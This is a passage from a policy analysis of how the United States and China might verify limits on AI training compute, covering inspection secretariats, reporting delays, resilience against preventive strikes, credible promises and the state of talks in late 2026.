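Until such proofs work, somebody has to look at the records. Daley would give the job to a technical secretariat that both countries govern. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access to a site only when the evidence suggested a violation.

A joint body can keep information useful for targeting from the rival only if its staff keep it secret, and some of them would be the rival's own citizens. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows how easily an intelligence service can use an international inspectorate. One safeguard would be to encrypt the raw records so that opening them requires a key from each side. The inspected state could then withhold its key when the records mattered most, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a violation. For equipment that can also enforce an agreement,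 Baker and colleagues suggest similarly requiring several parties to approve any action. That would stop one government from using the monitoring system to switch off its rival's chips.

Another way to protect individual sites is to publish only national totals, but these can still reveal sensitive information. If China's weekly total jumped by 30% in the same week that satellite images showed one site's cooling system working harder, an analyst could guess where the new run was. Daley warns that a series of totals may also show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and that figures on chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Rounding the figures reveals less but can hide a violation. If the secretariat rounded to the nearest 10% of the national stock, a run using 4% of the chips could leave the published total unchanged.

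Reciprocal access limits what each government asks for, as it did for the Americans in the missile talks of the 1980s. But equal access would reveal more about China than about the United States, because much less is already public about China's data centers. A fairer exchange might use remote checks in China and site visits in the United States, but an American president would find that hard to defend in Congress.

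### Delay and early warning

An owner would like a report on a training run to arrive after the run has finished and copies of the model exist elsewhere, because attacking the site would then achieve little. But that is too late for the watching state, since a regime that detects a forbidden run only then "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it.

Suppose a training run takes 20 weeks, and the rival needs 12 weeks to respond by imposing penalties or preparing defenses. To respond before the run ends, the rival has to hear about it within the first eight weeks. The builder would feel safe only if the report came after week 20, so no single reporting delay suits both.

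Fixed reporting dates make the problem worse. With an accurate report every 13 weeks, a cheater could start a run just after one report and stay hidden until only seven weeks of the run remained. The reports would eventually expose every run, but too late to deter cheating, so the effective p would be zero. In this example, the reports would have to come at least every eight weeks. Iraq planned something similar in 1990, intending to divert its uranium after a regular inspection.

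A joint body could ease the conflict by releasing different facts at different times. It could announce within days that a large run had begun somewhere in the country, and release the location and details only after the run had ended. It could also give the finishing date as a range, such as two to six months away, so that the rival didn't know the last day an attack would work. A nervous rival might respond to a vague date by striking early, as in Bas and Coe's model. But without the location, it would have to hit many sites at once, which would mean starting a far larger war.

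A warning is also safer if the rival can respond to it without attacking. Daley proposes continuous checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market.

### Making an attack less useful

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to avert attacks on AI development. A state can protect its projects so that an attack is unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that leaving the projects alone looks better than attacking them. Protection sometimes involves keeping secrets from inspectors, but none of the three depends on it.

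Protection can make up for lost secrecy. In the earlier example, an attack that meant losing 0.2 and might prevent a loss of 0.4 was worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded 50%. Suppose inspectors' information raises that chance from 40% to 80%. If spare capacity and backup power then halve it to 40%, an attack is again not worthwhile, even though the rival now has an accurate target list.

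The next table considers what different kinds of protection would do to verification. Its judgments go beyond Mueller's chapter.

| Measure | Value of a leaked target list | Detection | How a rival might interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger buildings and backup power at declared sites | Lower | Little change | Ordinary caution, unless the defenses are extreme |
| Spare chips and extra copies of models | Lower | Harder, because inspectors must account for idle chips | Insurance, or a reserve for a sudden large run |
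| Dispersal to many declared sites | Lower | Harder, because there are more sites to watch | Unclear |
| Concealment, decoys and underground sites | Much lower | Much harder | Likely preparation for a forbidden project |
| Better ability to trace attackers | Little change | Little change | Threatening only to a state planning sabotage |

A country that keeps a fifth of its chips idle can recover from an attack, but it can also start a large training run without buying anything. Inspectors could seal the idle chips, so that the rival would have some warning if the owner broke the seals to use them.

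Protection has other drawbacks. The owner pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed, so armoring a data center achieves little if its power lines are easy to cut. Companies may also resist paying for spare capacity if they don't expect an attack. Mueller still finds many resilience measures attractive because they don't threaten anyone. The ability to trace attackers doesn't threaten anyone either.

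Frelinger and Mueller build their strategy around resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its options open. Their approach does not require knowing how fast a rival is progressing, which helps because estimates are so poor. But a rival that can no longer stop a program still has reason to fear it. Defenses against AI-enabled weapons could reduce the shift in power, provided the weaker state has them too.

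Threats don't need to be secret, but the rival has to believe them. Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry would be enough, since a state that is losing the race might willingly accept damage to its weaker program in order to damage the leader's. He also says a state can make retaliation look more likely by placing valuable assets near civilians, whereas Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend keeping data centers away from them.

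Reassurance could include technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, more transparency, or even leaving AI projects deliberately vulnerable. Even a joint project between the United States and its allies that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington. Mueller expects slow results, because foreign observers tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions. He adds that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

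### Promises about how a state will use AI

A rival may worry less about how many chips a country has than about what that country will do with the resulting AI. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. A country can make such a promise without revealing addresses or schedules, but it is hard to make the promise believable.

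Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions would not reassure China. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 30 to a restrained American government, and 100 to an aggressive one that expects to dominate its rivals afterward. The aggressive government would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, so China could not learn from the payment which kind of government it faced. A useful signal has to leave a government worse off if it breaks its promise than if it keeps it.

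Patell and Guest suggest holding chips in escrow. The United States would house a large number of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This plan depends on the rival knowing where the chips are. But chips may be worth little compared with world dominance, and a country with a decisive advantage might take them back. Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf also suggest that chips abroad could be easy targets for a third party.

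A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems that can't or won't help anyone threaten another country's survival. Developers don't yet know how to make a model refuse such requests reliably, and a restricted model might help build an unrestricted successor. China would also need to check that the United States had no hidden unrestricted model. That would require tracking American compute, which brings back the problem of inspection.

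Intentions can change too. A new president may not share the views of the one who made the promise, and overwhelming power may change what a government wants. Regular diplomacy would let officials renew their assurances and find out whether rivals believed them. A well-meant measure can still backfire. If the Pentagon announced new oversight of AI-derived weapons in its most secret programs, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming soon.

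Restraint is more useful when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40% chance that a decisive AI advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy China's sovereignty. The chance of disaster is then 10%. A promise that halved the last figure would reduce the chance of disaster to 5%. In the earlier example of an open strike, where the watching state relies on its own intelligence, that would lower the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war from 2% to 1%. Even a partly convincing promise can therefore make an attack less attractive.

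### Who would accept monitoring

In the two-period game, deterrence lowers the investing state's payoff from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the watching state's from 1.0 to 1.4. The watching state could therefore compensate the investing state with between 0.3 and 0.4 and leave both better off.

If its rival would already attack on suspicion, the investing state's expected payoff is 0.6 whether monitoring is good or bad, so it loses nothing by admitting inspectors, provided that they don't make it easier to defeat. A leading state's attitude to inspection thus depends on whether it thinks it can finish its work undisturbed. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive war over AI is unlikely, Washington has good reason to think it can.

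China might accept monitoring in return for chips. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls affect harmless uses as well as military ones, and that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the bans. American companies would earn more, and the United States would learn something about what Chinese customers were doing. The monitoring would cover only imported chips, so China could still do its most sensitive work on domestic ones.

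The country in the lead is harder to compensate, because little that others could offer compares with lasting dominance. Fear of an accident might persuade it to hold back instead. Suppose that in the second period success would still bring the investing state 0.7, but a disaster would leave it with nothing. It would prefer restraint only if it put the chance of disaster above about 43%. If it valued a disaster at −0.7 instead of zero, that threshold would fall to about 21%. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds such risks to a series of game models of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

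Companies would also have to agree, since they own most of the hardware. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for instance by running it on different hardware or isolated networks. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to valuable markets or get help paying for compliance.

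As a precedent, Vaynman and Volpe point to missiles and space launchers, which looked much alike in the 1960s until the superpowers put their missiles in hardened silos and left their space rockets on open launch pads. If military and commercial AI were similarly separated, monitors could leave most commercial data centers alone. But a clearly marked military cluster would also be an obvious target, and the separation would do little to reassure a rival that feared the military use of ordinary commercial models.

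### Agreements and talks in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have announced no agreement that would let either check the other's chips or training runs. Their most concrete step came at a September summit in Washington, where they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

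The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it carries only what the sender chooses to report, so it can't show that a secret project doesn't exist. An honest alert might also reveal to a rival how capable the sender's models are. As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

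Before the US and Chinese presidents' third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, also cites Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sharing test methods could help both countries prevent accidents without revealing where any model was running. It would not show either country which models the other had.

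Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement is a promise about how AI will be used, like those Patell and Guest discuss, and neither side yet has a way to check it. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

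The American position fits what the models predict for a leader. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). A leader gives up little by talking but could lose its lead by allowing inspections.

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centers abroad. The restrictions may slow China down, but they also give its developers more reason to use Chinese hardware at home, which is harder for outsiders to count. AsiaOne reports that the two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle their tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
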